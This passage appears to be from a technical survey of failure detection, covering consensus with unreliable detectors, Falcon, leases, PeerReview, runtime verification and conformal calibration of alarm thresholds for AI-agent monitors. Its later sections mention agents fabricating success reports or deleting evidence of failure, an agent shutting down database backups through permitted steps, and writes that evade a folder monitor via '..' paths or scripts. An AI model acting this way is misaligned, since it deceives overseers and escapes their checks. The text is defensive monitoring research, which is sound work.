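If instead only D and E suspect A, then A, B and C adopt X, and A decides on X if their acceptances reach it first. Suppose A crashes before any other server learns of the decision. To make a proposal in round 2, B needs estimates from three servers, and any three of the five include at least one of A, B and C. That server's timestamp is 1, the largest there is, so B has to propose X. The same argument applies in every later round, because a larger timestamp can only come from a server that has adopted X again. Chandra and Toueg call such a value locked, since no other decision is possible once a majority has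 adopted it.

A single wrong suspicion can prevent a round from reaching a decision. If D's refusal is among the first three replies, A ends the round without deciding, even though A, B and C have all adopted X. X is still locked, and a later coordinator can complete the decision.

Servers consult the failure detector only in phase 3. A false suspicion can make a server refuse a proposal it would otherwise have accepted, but refusals never produce a decision. A missed crash can do more harm to progress, because if A crashes before sending its proposal and no server ever suspects it, the other servers all wait in phase 3 forever.

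The algorithm finishes because an eventually strong detector stops suspecting at least one correct server, say D. The next time D becomes coordinator after that, every correct server waits for its proposal and accepts it. Chandra and Toueg report that a slightly modified version reached consensus within two rounds in most runs.

Consensus algorithms that tolerate wrong suspicions are called indulgent, and they take extra time even when no suspicion is wrong. Dutta and Guerraoui prove that an indulgent algorithm that can survive t crashes needs at least t + 2 rounds of message exchange among the servers in the worst case, even if every message arrives on time. An algorithm that can rely on messages arriving on time needs only t + 1. For five servers that must survive two crashes, this means four rounds instead of three.

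### Why a majority must survive

If three of the five servers crash, the remaining two can never collect three replies. No wrong decision follows, but no decision follows either.

Chandra and Toueg's proof that even an eventually perfect detector cannot remove this limit compares three runs. Suppose an algorithm could reach consensus even if any three of the five servers crashed:

- D and E crash at the start, and all servers propose X. A, B and C must eventually decide on X, say after 40 seconds.
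- A, B and C crash at the start, and all servers propose Y. D and E must eventually decide on Y, say after 60 seconds.
- Nobody crashes. A, B and C propose X, while D and E propose Y. For 60 seconds, the network delays every message between the two groups, and each group suspects the other.

In the last run, A, B and C have the same information as in the first, so they decide on X after 40 seconds. D and E have the same information as in the second run and decide on Y after 60 seconds. All the suspicions then end, so the detector is still eventually perfect, but the servers have already made conflicting decisions.

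When a primary has only one backup, a single crash removes half the group, so the company must either add a third server or obtain a perfect detector. Leners and colleagues make the same comparison for Paxos, a widely used consensus algorithm that keeps copies of data identical even when several servers act as leader. To survive one crash, Paxos needs three copies, or two copies and a witness, while the simple primary and backup scheme needs two copies and a detector that is never wrong. Their implementation of the simple scheme was also 21% shorter, with 1,388 lines of code compared with 1,759 for Paxos, although code length is only a rough measure of complexity.

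In *A Realistic Look At Failure Detectors*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui prove that when any number of servers may crash, consensus always requires a perfect detector, excluding imaginary detectors that can predict future crashes. Suppose A could decide without any information from E while E was still alive. Every server except E might then crash, and E might decide on something else. So before deciding, A must receive information from every server that has not crashed, either directly or through others.

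This requirement can also be used to build the detector. The servers run consensus repeatedly, and whenever they reach a decision without information from E, they can conclude that E has crashed. An algorithm that can survive any number of crashes can therefore be used to detect crashes perfectly.

Like terminating reliable broadcast, non-blocking atomic commit has no indulgent solution even with a healthy majority, according to Chandra and Toueg. It is the problem behind the database transaction above. The servers may commit only if all of them vote yes, and they must commit if all vote yes and none fails. Suppose A's vote is missing. The other servers cannot commit without it, but if A is healthy and its yes vote is late, they must not abort. If A has crashed, they cannot wait for it forever.

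### Forcing a suspected server to stop

The proof that a complete detector must sometimes be wrong assumes that the detector only observes servers. If the system also stops every server it suspects, it can make a false suspicion true before anyone acts on it.

Chandra and Toueg describe how Isis, a toolkit for building fault-tolerant distributed programs, handled suspected crashes. When the system suspected a process, a group membership protocol removed it from all its groups, which effectively forced it to crash. The remaining programs could not distinguish a crashed process from a healthy one that Isis had removed, so to them the detector appeared never to make a mistake. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues suggest that their result explains why so many reliable systems depend on such a membership service.

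Isis relied on false suspicions being rare. Each one made it lose a healthy process, and too many could shut down the whole system, so its timeouts were longer than 10 seconds. Chandra and Toueg argue that an indulgent algorithm can use a timeout close to the average delay, while a system like Isis needs one close to the worst-case delay.

The difference in cost can be large. Suppose a short timeout leads to 20 false suspicions a day. If each wastes a consensus round of 50 milliseconds, the company loses one second a day. If each removes a healthy server that takes a minute to restart and rejoin, it loses 20 minutes of server time a day. (These numbers are illustrative.)

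Removing a process from a group also does not necessarily stop it. If the network fails between process A and the rest of the group, notice of its removal may never reach A. The other processes can ignore A's messages, which protects the data they manage together, but A may still give programs answers from an outdated list or write to a storage server outside the group. If the network splits the group in two, each part may try to remove the other, so the group needs a rule such as "only a majority may continue" to prevent this.

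Crashing suspected machines does not remove the need for timing assumptions. Chandra and Toueg cite a proof that servers cannot solve the group membership problem without any timing assumptions, even if they may crash healthy processes they wrongly suspect.

### Falcon: faster detection and smaller kills

A blunter way to make a suspicion true is to shut down the suspect's entire machine. Engineers call this STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". Leners and colleagues explain that it is easy to get any two of fast detection, reliable detection and little disruption, but hard to get all three. Waiting until there is no doubt makes detection slow. Shutting machines down at the first sign of trouble makes it fast and reliable but destroys work on healthy machines.

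Their detector, Falcon, is designed to ease this conflict by gathering better evidence. It places monitoring modules, called spies, in four layers of a data centre system: the application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. The module that can kill a layer sits in the layer below, so it can still act when the layer it monitors has frozen.

Each layer gives a more direct sign of a crash than a missing heartbeat. If a program is no longer in the operating system's process table, it is certainly dead. To check the operating system itself, Falcon has a small program increase a counter every millisecond, and a module outside the virtual machine checks every 100 milliseconds that the counter has moved. At the network switch, Falcon looks for traffic from the physical machine. If it sees none for 100 milliseconds, it sends a probe and waits up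 to another 120 milliseconds, with retries, for a reply.

Falcon reports a layer's crash immediately if the crash is certain, but if it is only suspected, Falcon kills the layer and waits for confirmation before reporting it. At the lowest level, killing a machine means shutting down its port on the switch. The machine may keep running, but it can no longer affect anything beyond the switch.

Leners and colleagues injected seven kinds of failure 200 times each and measured how long detection took. In a separate test, they recorded which part of the system Falcon killed.

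| Injected failure | Median detection time | Falcon's action |
|---|---|---|
| Module inside the application reports a fault | 75.5 ms | Kills the application |
| Virtual machine exits | 160 ms | None needed |
| Physical machine loses its network connection | 197 ms | Shuts down the switch port |
| Operating system fails (three kinds) | 197–207 ms | Kills the virtual machine's operating system |
| Application crashes | 369 ms | None needed |

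For comparison, a detector with a fixed 10-second timeout and a check every 5 seconds takes between 5 and 10 seconds to detect a failure. However, the times in the table come from a version of Falcon that reports suspicions without killing anything, so in cases that require a kill, they exclude the time to kill the layer and confirm that it has stopped. The failures were also artificial, and Leners and colleagues call the evaluation an initial validation.

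Faster signals help even when the application tolerates mistakes. ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs coordinate, can already recover from a false suspicion of its leader. The version of Falcon that does not kill cut ZooKeeper's median outage after an operating system or machine failure to about one-sixth of its length. Most of the remaining outage was recovery time, which was about two seconds.

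Falcon still kills healthy systems. Leners and colleagues tested it under seven temporary conditions that were not failures, such as a heavily loaded processor, and it killed something in two of them. When virtual machines competed for memory, some stopped running for so long that Falcon killed their operating systems. When heavy traffic flooded the network between physical machines, Falcon disconnected a machine in 4 of 15 runs. It avoided other false alarms by using information unavailable to a remote observer. For example, it measures an application's response time by how much processor time the application has used, so an application waiting for its turn on a busy machine does not appear to have crashed.

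Falcon has a long overall timeout, five minutes in the experiments, to catch failures that its spies miss. When the timeout expires, Falcon tries to kill the application. If it gets no confirmation within about three seconds, it tries to kill the next layer down, and so on.

If the network fails between Falcon and the switch, no kill command can get through, so Falcon reports nothing and waits until the connection returns. B does not take over during the wait, so the task list has no usable primary if A really has crashed. This preserves safety but not liveness. Leners and colleagues consider the wait acceptable because such a failure probably disables other essential services too. That is plausible within one data centre, but they acknowledge that Falcon would block more often if it monitored machines in another.

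Falcon's reliability also depends on its software being correct. Leners and colleagues never saw Falcon report a running system as crashed, but they say they would have to formally verify the code to fully guarantee that it never will.

### Servers that stop without a command

A server can also stop itself when it loses contact, which removes the need for a kill command. Fetzer (2003), in *Perfect failure detection in timed asynchronous systems*, shows that this makes perfect detection possible if each computer can measure time intervals with a known maximum error and has a watchdog, a timer that crashes the computer unless a program keeps resetting it. Fetzer built such a system from standard hardware and software, and also shows that some systems can detect crashed processes perfectly without a hardware watchdog.

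The timing works even when message delays have no limit. Suppose A regularly sends heartbeats to B, and B acknowledges them. Each acknowledgement lets A run until 10 seconds after it sent the corresponding heartbeat, and the watchdog crashes A if no newer acknowledgement arrives before then. B receives each heartbeat after A sends it, so if both clocks were exact, B could stop acknowledging heartbeats, wait 10 seconds after receiving the last one it acknowledged, and know that A had crashed. A late acknowledgement could not extend A's time, because A counts from when it sent the heartbeat.

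Clock errors make the wait slightly longer. If each clock can run fast or slow so that a measured interval differs from the true one by at most a fraction ε, then a watchdog set to L seconds fires after at most L(1 + ε) seconds of real time. If B measures a wait of W seconds, at least W(1 − ε) seconds have really passed. B is therefore safe if

W ≥ L(1 + ε) / (1 − ε).

For L = 10 seconds and a clock error of 1%, B must wait about 10.2 seconds. This calculation assumes a limit on clock errors, which is a weaker assumption than a limit on network delays. In *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model*, Cristian and Fetzer (1999) measured message delays, scheduling delays and clock drift, and found that a model with usable clocks but no guarantee that messages arrive on time described networks of workstations well.

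The drawback is that a network fault can crash a healthy server even if no one suspected it had crashed. In the example, a crash of the backup, B, would also bring down the primary, A, because B's acknowledgements would stop and A's watchdog would then crash A. A practical design needs the acknowledgements to come from something more dependable than a single backup. The guarantee fails if the watchdog is broken, since B would then take over while A was still running.

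A lease uses the same timing without crashing the server. It is a permission that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. A may change the task list only while it holds the lease, and B cannot obtain the lease until A's has expired. If A loses contact with the service that grants leases, it stops making changes but keeps running, and it can apply for a new lease when the connection returns. A false alarm therefore leaves A idle for a while but does not shut down a healthy process. But if the service fails for longer than the lease lasts, every primary that depends on it must stop making changes.

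Chubby prevents two primaries in a similar way, as Leners and colleagues describe. The primary holds a lock and maintains a session with Chubby, which releases the lock only after the primary loses its session. Chubby uses Paxos to keep its own copies consistent, so it can tolerate wrong suspicions among its servers while giving other programs a simple rule for which one is the primary. Takeover is slow because the session timeout of at least 12 seconds has to run out even after a real crash.

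A lease that depends on software can fail if the holder pauses between checking the lease and acting on it. Suppose A checks its lease with 0.1 seconds left, and the operating system then suspends A for five seconds. When A resumes, it may write to the list without checking again, although B has taken over. *Accurate Timeout Detection Despite Arbitrary Processing Delays* (Ma and Wang, 2018) addresses such delays with a mechanism called SafeTimer. It blocks a sender that cannot send its heartbeats and checks for heartbeats waiting at the receiver before reporting a failure.

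A write that A sent while its lease was valid may still be in the network when B takes over, and reach a storage server afterward. Even a perfect detector does not prevent this, because A can send a write just before it crashes. The system can guard against such writes by giving each new primary a higher number and having the storage server refuse any write with a lower number than one it has already accepted. The server would still accept A's late write if it arrived before B's first one, so B also has to register its number with the server before reading the current list.

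### What a suspicion permits

In *Improving availability in distributed systems with failure informers*, Leners, Gupta and colleagues (2013) point out that a system's correctness depends on what its failure reports mean. For the task list, B can take over if a report means that A has stopped, but if it means only that A may have stopped, the system can take only steps that are safe with A still running. A missed crash usually causes only a delay, because the detectors are complete, meaning that they eventually suspect every crashed machine.

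| Guarantee | Permitted response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, because known timing limits always hold | B takes over immediately | None while the limits hold; two primaries if a message exceeds them | No primary until B detects the crash |
| Never wrong, because the system stops every suspect first | B takes over after confirmation that A has stopped, or after A's watchdog or lease has expired | A healthy server killed or left idle | No primary until a backup timeout, watchdog or lease expires |
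| Eventually right | Servers refuse the coordinator and try the next one; every decision needs a majority | A wasted round of consensus | Servers wait for the crashed coordinator until they suspect it |
| None | The same as for "eventually right", because safety does not depend on the detector | A wasted round each time, possibly without end | Possibly no further decisions |

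## Which failures a monitor can prove

A crashed server sends nothing, so other machines can only infer the crash from its silence. A misbehaving server may send a message that no healthy server would send, which gives the recipient evidence of the fault. For some kinds of wrong behaviour, a monitor can therefore raise an alarm that is certainly correct, even if messages can take any amount of time and nobody has shut down the suspected server.

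### Forbidden messages and missing ones

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which servers check one another for Byzantine faults, in which a machine may do anything, including deliberately deceive others. Each server is supposed to follow a known protocol, and it can break that protocol by sending a message that a correct server would not have sent or by ignoring one that a correct server would have accepted.

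*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, considers a server that has to grant a certain request. If the server sends a refusal, that message proves it is faulty. If it acts as though it never received the request, there is no proof, because the network may have delayed the request or the reply.

PeerReview gives one of three verdicts on each server:

| Verdict | Meaning | Can a correct server receive it? |
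|---|---|---|
| Trusted | There is no proof of a fault and no unanswered message | Yes |
| Suspected | The server has not yet answered something that a correct server would answer | Yes, but never permanently |
| Exposed | There is proof that the server broke the protocol | No |

PeerReview's guarantee about suspicions is weaker than an eventually perfect detector's, because a slow but correct server may alternate between "trusted" and "suspected" forever. If a server never answers, every correct server eventually suspects it permanently. If a server sends a forbidden message that affects a correct server, PeerReview eventually exposes or permanently suspects some faulty server, though this may be one that helped hide the message rather than the one that sent it.

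After an exposure, the other servers can permanently exclude the faulty one, but a suspicion only justifies refusing to work with a server until it answers. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend this response to suspicion because it isolates a server that refuses to cooperate and only delays a slow one.

### How a signed log makes exposure safe

Proving a failure sometimes requires more than one message. In an example from *PeerReview*, server B has 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 8 units to server C and then 5 to server A, although C has returned nothing. A and C each receive a message that is legal on its own, but the two messages together show that B has promised 13 units.

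PeerReview brings such evidence together by making every server keep a log of the messages it sends and receives. The log depends on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint of log entry k is

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

where H is the hash function, sₖ is the entry's sequence number, tₖ its type (such as "sent" or "received"), cₖ its content, and ‖ joins pieces of data together. Because each fingerprint includes the previous one, changing an old entry changes all the later fingerprints.

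Whenever B sends a message, it attaches the latest fingerprint with its digital signature. A and C therefore each hold a signed statement that fixes everything in B's log up to the grant they received. They forward these statements to B's witnesses, a group of servers that check B. A witness then asks B for its log, and B has no good way out:

| What B does | What the witness finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
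| Hands over the complete log | A correct server would have kept A's request waiting | Exposed |
| Deletes the grant to C from the log | The log does not match the fingerprint that C received | Exposed |
| Keeps one log for A and another for C | No single log contains both signed fingerprints | Exposed |
| Does not reply | Nothing, because B may just be slow | Suspected until it replies |

To check the complete log, the witness runs its own copy of the software B should be running (the reference implementation). It starts from a saved state, feeds in the messages B received and compares the results with the messages B sent. This check requires the software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so that any difference proves a fault.

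A correct server cannot be exposed as faulty, because it keeps only one log, and that log always matches its signatures and the replay. Even a group of faulty servers cannot frame it. Any server can repeat the check on the signed evidence, so none has to take an accusation on trust. Haeberlen and colleagues call this evidence a "signed confession".

Some of PeerReview's assumptions protect correct servers, while others only help it catch faulty ones. If someone could forge signatures, or if the software were not deterministic, PeerReview could wrongly expose a correct server as faulty. If all of a faulty server's witnesses were also faulty, that server could escape detection, but the witnesses still could not produce proof against a correct server.

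This lets a company save money on detection without risking false exposures. Suppose that up to 10% of 1,000 servers may be faulty. Guaranteeing that every faulty server has at least one correct witness requires 100 witnesses per server. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, 6 are enough if the company accepts a 0.1% chance that some server has only faulty witnesses, and exposures remain just as reliable.

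PeerReview detects and proves a fault only after the fault has affected a correct server. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore consider PeerReview insufficient on its own where a fault could do serious and irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a file.

### Rules that a finite log can break

PeerReview needs a program that defines everything a server should do, but a monitor can also check one written rule at a time. In runtime verification, a tool translates a rule into a small monitoring program that reads the events of a run one by one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) uses rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

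These rules describe complete runs, which may go on forever, but a monitor only ever knows the beginning of a run. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

- **False:** no possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule.
- **True:** every possible continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

They argue that with only two verdicts, engineers could not tell a run that can no longer break the rule from one that has not broken it yet.

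Take the rule that a coding agent must never write outside the folder /work/payroll. In the logic this is

G ¬outside,

where G means "always", ¬ means "not", and "outside" stands for a write outside the folder. The monitor needs only two states, one for "no outside write so far" and one for "violated".

| Event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent reads /work/billing/rates.csv | Inconclusive |
| The agent writes /work/payroll/tax.py | Inconclusive |
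| The agent writes /work/billing/rates.csv | False |
| The agent restores the old version of rates.csv | False |

This is a safety rule, so a "false" verdict is final even after the agent restores the file. Bauer and colleagues also prove that their monitors reach each verdict at the earliest event that justifies it. But the verdict for this rule can never be "true", because a later write could always break it.

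Other rules behave differently:

| Rule | Can a log prove a violation? | Can a log prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never write outside the folder | Yes | No |
| Run the tests at some point | No | Yes, once the agent has run them |
| Write nothing outside the folder until the user approves, which must happen eventually | Yes, if an outside write comes first | Yes, if approval comes first |
| Eventually answer every question | No | No |
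| Answer every question within ten minutes | Yes | No |

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the liveness rule that every question is eventually answered, because an open question may still receive an answer and a user may always ask another. A four-valued version of the logic gives provisional verdicts instead, such as "possibly false" while a question is open. The monitor withdraws this verdict when the answer arrives, so the verdict works much like a suspicion.

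Adding a deadline turns the liveness rule into a safety rule. Once ten minutes have passed without an answer, the violation is certain, provided the monitor's clock is accurate. Similarly, a missing heartbeat proves a crash only if there is a known limit on how late a heartbeat can be. But a missed deadline proves only that the agent is late, since it may still answer after the ten minutes are up.

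Monitors for such rules usually take little computation to run. Bauer and colleagues built them for a standard collection of rule patterns, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. A company can therefore prevent violations by checking each write before it happens and refusing any that would make the verdict "false". Refusing actions cannot enforce a liveness rule, such as a rule that an agent must eventually answer a question, because it does not make the agent act.

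### What the certainty covers

The monitor's verdict is certain about whether the recorded events break the written rule. Whether anything has gone wrong is another matter.

The record may be incomplete or misleading. An agent that asks to write to /work/payroll/../billing/rates.csv would actually write to the billing folder, because ".." means "one folder up". A monitor that checks only the beginning of the path would miss this. If an agent starts a script that writes outside the payroll folder, a log of the agent's tool calls would contain the command that started the script but not the write. The write would appear in the operating system's log of file changes.

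A log kept by the software that runs an AI agent's tools is better evidence than the agent's own account. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, warn that agents under pressure may fabricate reports of success or delete evidence of failure, and call for logs that agents cannot modify. But even a complete and secure log records only what a system received, which may be false. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Detecting this fault requires outside information, such as readings from a nearby station.

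The rule may also fail to express what its author wanted. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a cooperative storage system whose users choose how much space to contribute. If the protocol allows them to choose zero, PeerReview cannot expose users who contribute nothing, even though such users defeat the purpose of the system. The folder rule has the same weakness, because an agent could delete every payroll record inside /work/payroll without breaking it.

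A proven violation can still be a false alarm in practice. If an engineer asks the agent to correct a shared file in /work/billing, the agent breaks the folder rule by doing its job. The monitor correctly returns the verdict "false", but the agent has not exceeded its task. The company can reasonably refuse the write and check with the engineer, but it would need other evidence before treating the agent as dangerous.

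### Failures behind a healthy signal

Written rules and heartbeats both miss failures that leave the signal they check looking normal. Engineers knew about this problem long before AI agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) reports that partial and hidden faults cause most incidents in the Microsoft cloud systems its authors worked with. In one example, the part of a server that handles requests is stuck, but the part that sends heartbeats still works, so the failure detector reports the server as healthy while users get no answers.

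Huang and colleagues define gray failure by this disagreement:

| | Users notice no problem | At least one user notices a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports "healthy" | No failure, or one that is still hidden | Gray failure |
| Detector reports a fault | Early warning or false alarm | Detected failure, such as a crash |

In an incident on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, virtual machines lost most of their network connectivity, which a faulty driver can cause, for example. Their heartbeats reached the detector by a local route that did not use the network, so the detector raised no alarm before a user complained. It correctly registered that the heartbeats were arriving, but this did not show that users had a working network connection.

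A correct alarm can also lead to a harmful response if it points to the wrong fault. In another Azure incident, a storage server had almost no space left, but a reporting bug kept this information from reaching the software that distributed the data. The software kept sending data to the server, which repeatedly crashed and rebooted. A monitor correctly detected the reboots and took the server out of service. This put more pressure on the remaining servers, which failed in the same way until the problem spread through the system.

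Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something closer to what users experience, for example by sending test messages between servers and timing them. This is harder for AI agents, because users often need a correct answer or a sensible action, and there may be no simple test for either.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) calls a failure silent if the agent returns a wrong, outdated or unsupported result and the surrounding software does not detect it. Explicit signs of failure, such as a tool timeout or a wrongly formatted argument, are easy to check, but others, such as two sources that contradict each other, have to be interpreted.

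In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common silent failures are in systems of several cooperating AI agents. They assembled 12 such systems and ran each at least 20 times, for up to 10 minutes per run. Their failure analysis appears to cover only three of the systems, which used different designs to solve the same tasks. The agents ran on small models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another language model judged whether their answers were correct.

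Silent failures, in which the system finished normally and returned a plausible but unusable answer, made up 75.17% of all failures. Missing or insufficiently detailed output accounted for 47.61% of failures, and wrong facts or names for another 27.66%. These two categories seem to be the silent ones, although they add up to 75.27%. A monitor that looked only for timeouts and exceptions, which are errors that the software itself reports, would have caught about 8% of failures. Adding a simple check for empty answers would have caught another 16%.

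The exact percentage deserves little weight. It is a share of failures, not of runs, and newer or larger models may fail in different ways. It also depends on the judge. When Ma and colleagues had three other language models judge the same outputs, the models often agreed on whether an answer was correct but disagreed on the type of failure. In one case, an agent replied that its tools could not determine which country a politician came from. One judge classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact, which apparently moves it from the explicit failures to the silent ones. Still, many such disagreements would not close the gap between 8% and 75%.

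### Why agents escape the classical guarantees

Several position papers from 2026 argue that AI agents break the assumptions of classical failure detectors. Steinder and Franke point out that these detectors assume a component either runs or has crashed, and that others can observe which. But an agent can return an HTTP success code with a wrong answer. He and Yu (2026), in *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, describe participants that are online, authorised and working, but whose actions are semantically wrong. In one of their examples, an agent has to use computing resources more efficiently. It moves programs between machines in small steps, each permitted, and eventually shuts down the backup copies of a database.

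The argument is right about crash detectors, but detectors such as PeerReview do not rely on faulty servers simply stopping. PeerReview fails instead because it needs deterministic software. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so, as Steinder and Franke note, the same inputs lead to a different run each time. A witness that replayed an agent's log would find differences even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

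Even if recording the random choices let a witness reproduce a run exactly, a matching replay would prove only that the output came from that model. PeerReview uses a reference implementation to define correct behaviour, but a language model's own behaviour cannot serve as that definition, because the question is whether the model behaved correctly.

Using other models as checkers has a similar weakness. PeerReview needs at least one correct server among a suspect and its witnesses. Models from the same family can make the same mistake, so three of them may be little better than one as witnesses. He and Yu describe three monitoring agents built on the same family of models that all mistake a brief network delay for a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary switch to a backup.

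Steinder and Franke also argue that runtime verification requires a complete formal specification of what an agent should do, which nobody knows how to write. That is true for detecting every failure, but checking a single rule requires neither a complete specification nor a deterministic agent. The monitor for the folder rule is deterministic, so anyone who reruns it on the same log will get the same verdict. Companies can be certain that an alarm is correct wherever they can define the forbidden act precisely in terms of recorded events. Most of the failures in *MAESTRO* were not of this kind. A rule such as "never give a wrong answer" is easy to write, but the log doesn't show which answers are wrong.

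A second model or program can try to verify the answers. Suresh Babu and Agrawal reduced silent failures to 0% this way in a controlled test where they deliberately injected faults, but this result doesn't guarantee that verification will catch other faults.

### Detecting hallucinations from examples

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as true. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) studies whether any algorithm could learn to detect hallucinations from examples.

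In this mathematical model, a "language" is the set of all correct statements. The detector is given a collection of candidate languages that includes the correct one, but not which one it is. The language model under test is represented by the set of all statements it can generate, and it hallucinates if any of them is incorrect. The detector receives correct statements one at a time, in an order that eventually includes all of them, and after each one it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if its verdicts are always right from some point on.

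Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations is as hard as identifying the true language in a collection of candidates, a problem that Gold studied in 1967. Identifying the language from correct examples alone is impossible for most collections, so detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is also impossible for most collections.

Suppose, for example, that a language model can generate any positive whole number as an order number. The valid order numbers either run from 1 to some unknown limit or have no limit. The model hallucinates if there is a limit, because it can generate numbers above it, but not otherwise.

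An opponent who chooses the examples can defeat any detector:

1. The opponent repeats the number 1 until the detector reports a hallucinating model. The detector must do so eventually, because 1 may be the only valid number.
2. The opponent then repeats the number 2 until the detector again reports a hallucinating model. It must do so eventually, because 2 may be the limit.
3. The opponent continues in this way with 3, 4 and every later number.

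The complete sequence contains every positive whole number, so it is a valid sequence of examples for the case without a limit. In that case the model never hallucinates, yet the detector wrongly reports hallucination infinitely often. The proof resembles the one about slow servers, because at every moment the detector's observations fit both a faulty system and a healthy one.

Karbasi and colleagues show that detection in the limit is always possible if the detector eventually receives every possible statement, including errors, labelled as correct or incorrect. In the example, the detector can start with the verdict that the model does not hallucinate, and change it permanently once it receives a number that is labelled invalid and that the model can generate. If the valid numbers have a limit, an invalid number will eventually appear, and if they have none, the first verdict is correct.

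"In the limit" is again an eventual guarantee, like that of an eventually perfect detector, so nobody knows when the verdicts have become reliable. But if the labels are correct, an alarm from the detector in the example proves a failure, because the detector has found a false statement that the model can generate. The absence of an alarm may only mean that the relevant example has not arrived yet. "The model never generates a false statement" is a safety rule, and the labels provide the evidence needed to prove a violation.

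The theory leaves out much of what a company needs to know about a monitor. The detector classifies the whole model rather than a particular answer, and it puts a model that makes one mistake in a million statements in the same class as one that is usually wrong. Every language model in use today generates some false statements, so the correct classification is already known. The theory also puts no limit on how many labelled examples the detector may need, and it assumes that the labels are correct and the facts do not change.

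The impossibility result is similarly narrow. It covers detectors that learn only from correct statements and must eventually stop making mistakes, whatever order the examples come in. A detector that looks up sources or runs an agent's code has more information. A monitor can also be useful if it catches most wrong answers and keeps false alarms below a stated rate. Engineers can test that statistical claim on a sample of labelled cases.

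## Setting an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Most failures of AI agents leave no proof in the logs. For these failures, a monitor can only score how suspicious a task looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so any alarm may be false. A company can still keep the false alarm rate on future tasks within a limit, such as 5%, by using a calibration set that resembles those tasks to choose the threshold. It does not need to know how the monitor computes its scores.

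### Choosing the threshold

False alarms only happen on tasks where the agent behaved properly, so the company can limit them using such tasks alone. Calibration takes four steps:

1. The company finishes building the monitor and stops changing it.
2. It collects tasks that it did not use for training, has engineers label them, and keeps the safe ones.
3. It runs the monitor on each safe task and records the highest score at any step, because this score determines whether the task would set off an alarm.
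4. It picks the lowest threshold at which few enough of these tasks would set off an alarm.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, worked out how many are few enough, and Schirmer and colleagues apply their rule to language models. Let n be the number of safe calibration tasks, R̂(λ) the share of them that set off an alarm at threshold λ, and α the limit. The company picks the lowest λ for which

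n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

(Schirmer and colleagues use scores where low means danger, so they pick the highest λ instead.)

If k of the n tasks set off an alarm, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). The extra 1 counts the next safe task as if it were certain to cause a false alarm. With 99 safe tasks and a limit of 5%, (k + 1)/100 can be at most 0.05, so at most 4 tasks can set off an alarm. The threshold is the fifth-highest score, and the monitor raises an alarm on any task that scores above it.

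The guarantee holds if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 safe tasks and one new safe task is equally likely. The new task's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The task causes a false alarm only if its score exceeds the fifth-highest of the other 99, which puts it among the top five of all 100. The chance of that is at most 5%. This bound depends only on the ranks of the scores, so it holds however the scores are distributed.

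The argument fails if the company uses the same 99 tasks to choose the monitor. Suppose it tries ten monitors on them and keeps the one that looks best. That monitor may have looked best partly by luck, so its scores on new tasks will tend to look worse. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out the same problem when someone uses the calibration data to choose between two prediction models.

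The rule also requires an error that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. False alarms meet this condition, but the share of alarms that are false does not, because a stricter threshold may remove proportionally more correct alarms than false ones. The company therefore can't use this rule to guarantee that at most a third of its alarms will be false.

### An average limit and a confident one

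The guarantee that comes with this rule is

E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where λ̂ is the chosen threshold and R(λ̂) is the true false alarm rate at that threshold. The average, E, runs over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. In practice, the company draws one set and keeps one threshold. If its 99 safe tasks happened to look unusually innocent, the threshold is too low, and there will be too many false alarms every day until the next calibration.

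The actual false alarm rate depends on which tasks happen to be in the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that if the tasks are independent and no two scores are equal, this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters α(n + 1) and (1 − α)(n + 1). For 99 calibration tasks and a 5% limit, its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets lead to an actual rate above 5%, and one in twenty leads to a rate above 9%. With 9,999 tasks, the standard deviation is 0.2 points.

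Angelopoulos and colleagues observed a similar spread in medical images. They capped the average share of a gut polyp that a model may miss at 10%, and repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 1,000 images each time. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

A company that recalibrates every week with fresh tasks can accept this, because lower error rates in some weeks will roughly offset higher rates in others. A company that sets one threshold for a year has more reason to want a guarantee that this particular threshold will probably meet the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) warn in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* that even if the error rate on a sample is held to the limit, the true rate is still likely to be much higher.

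A method from Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, gives the stronger guarantee

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

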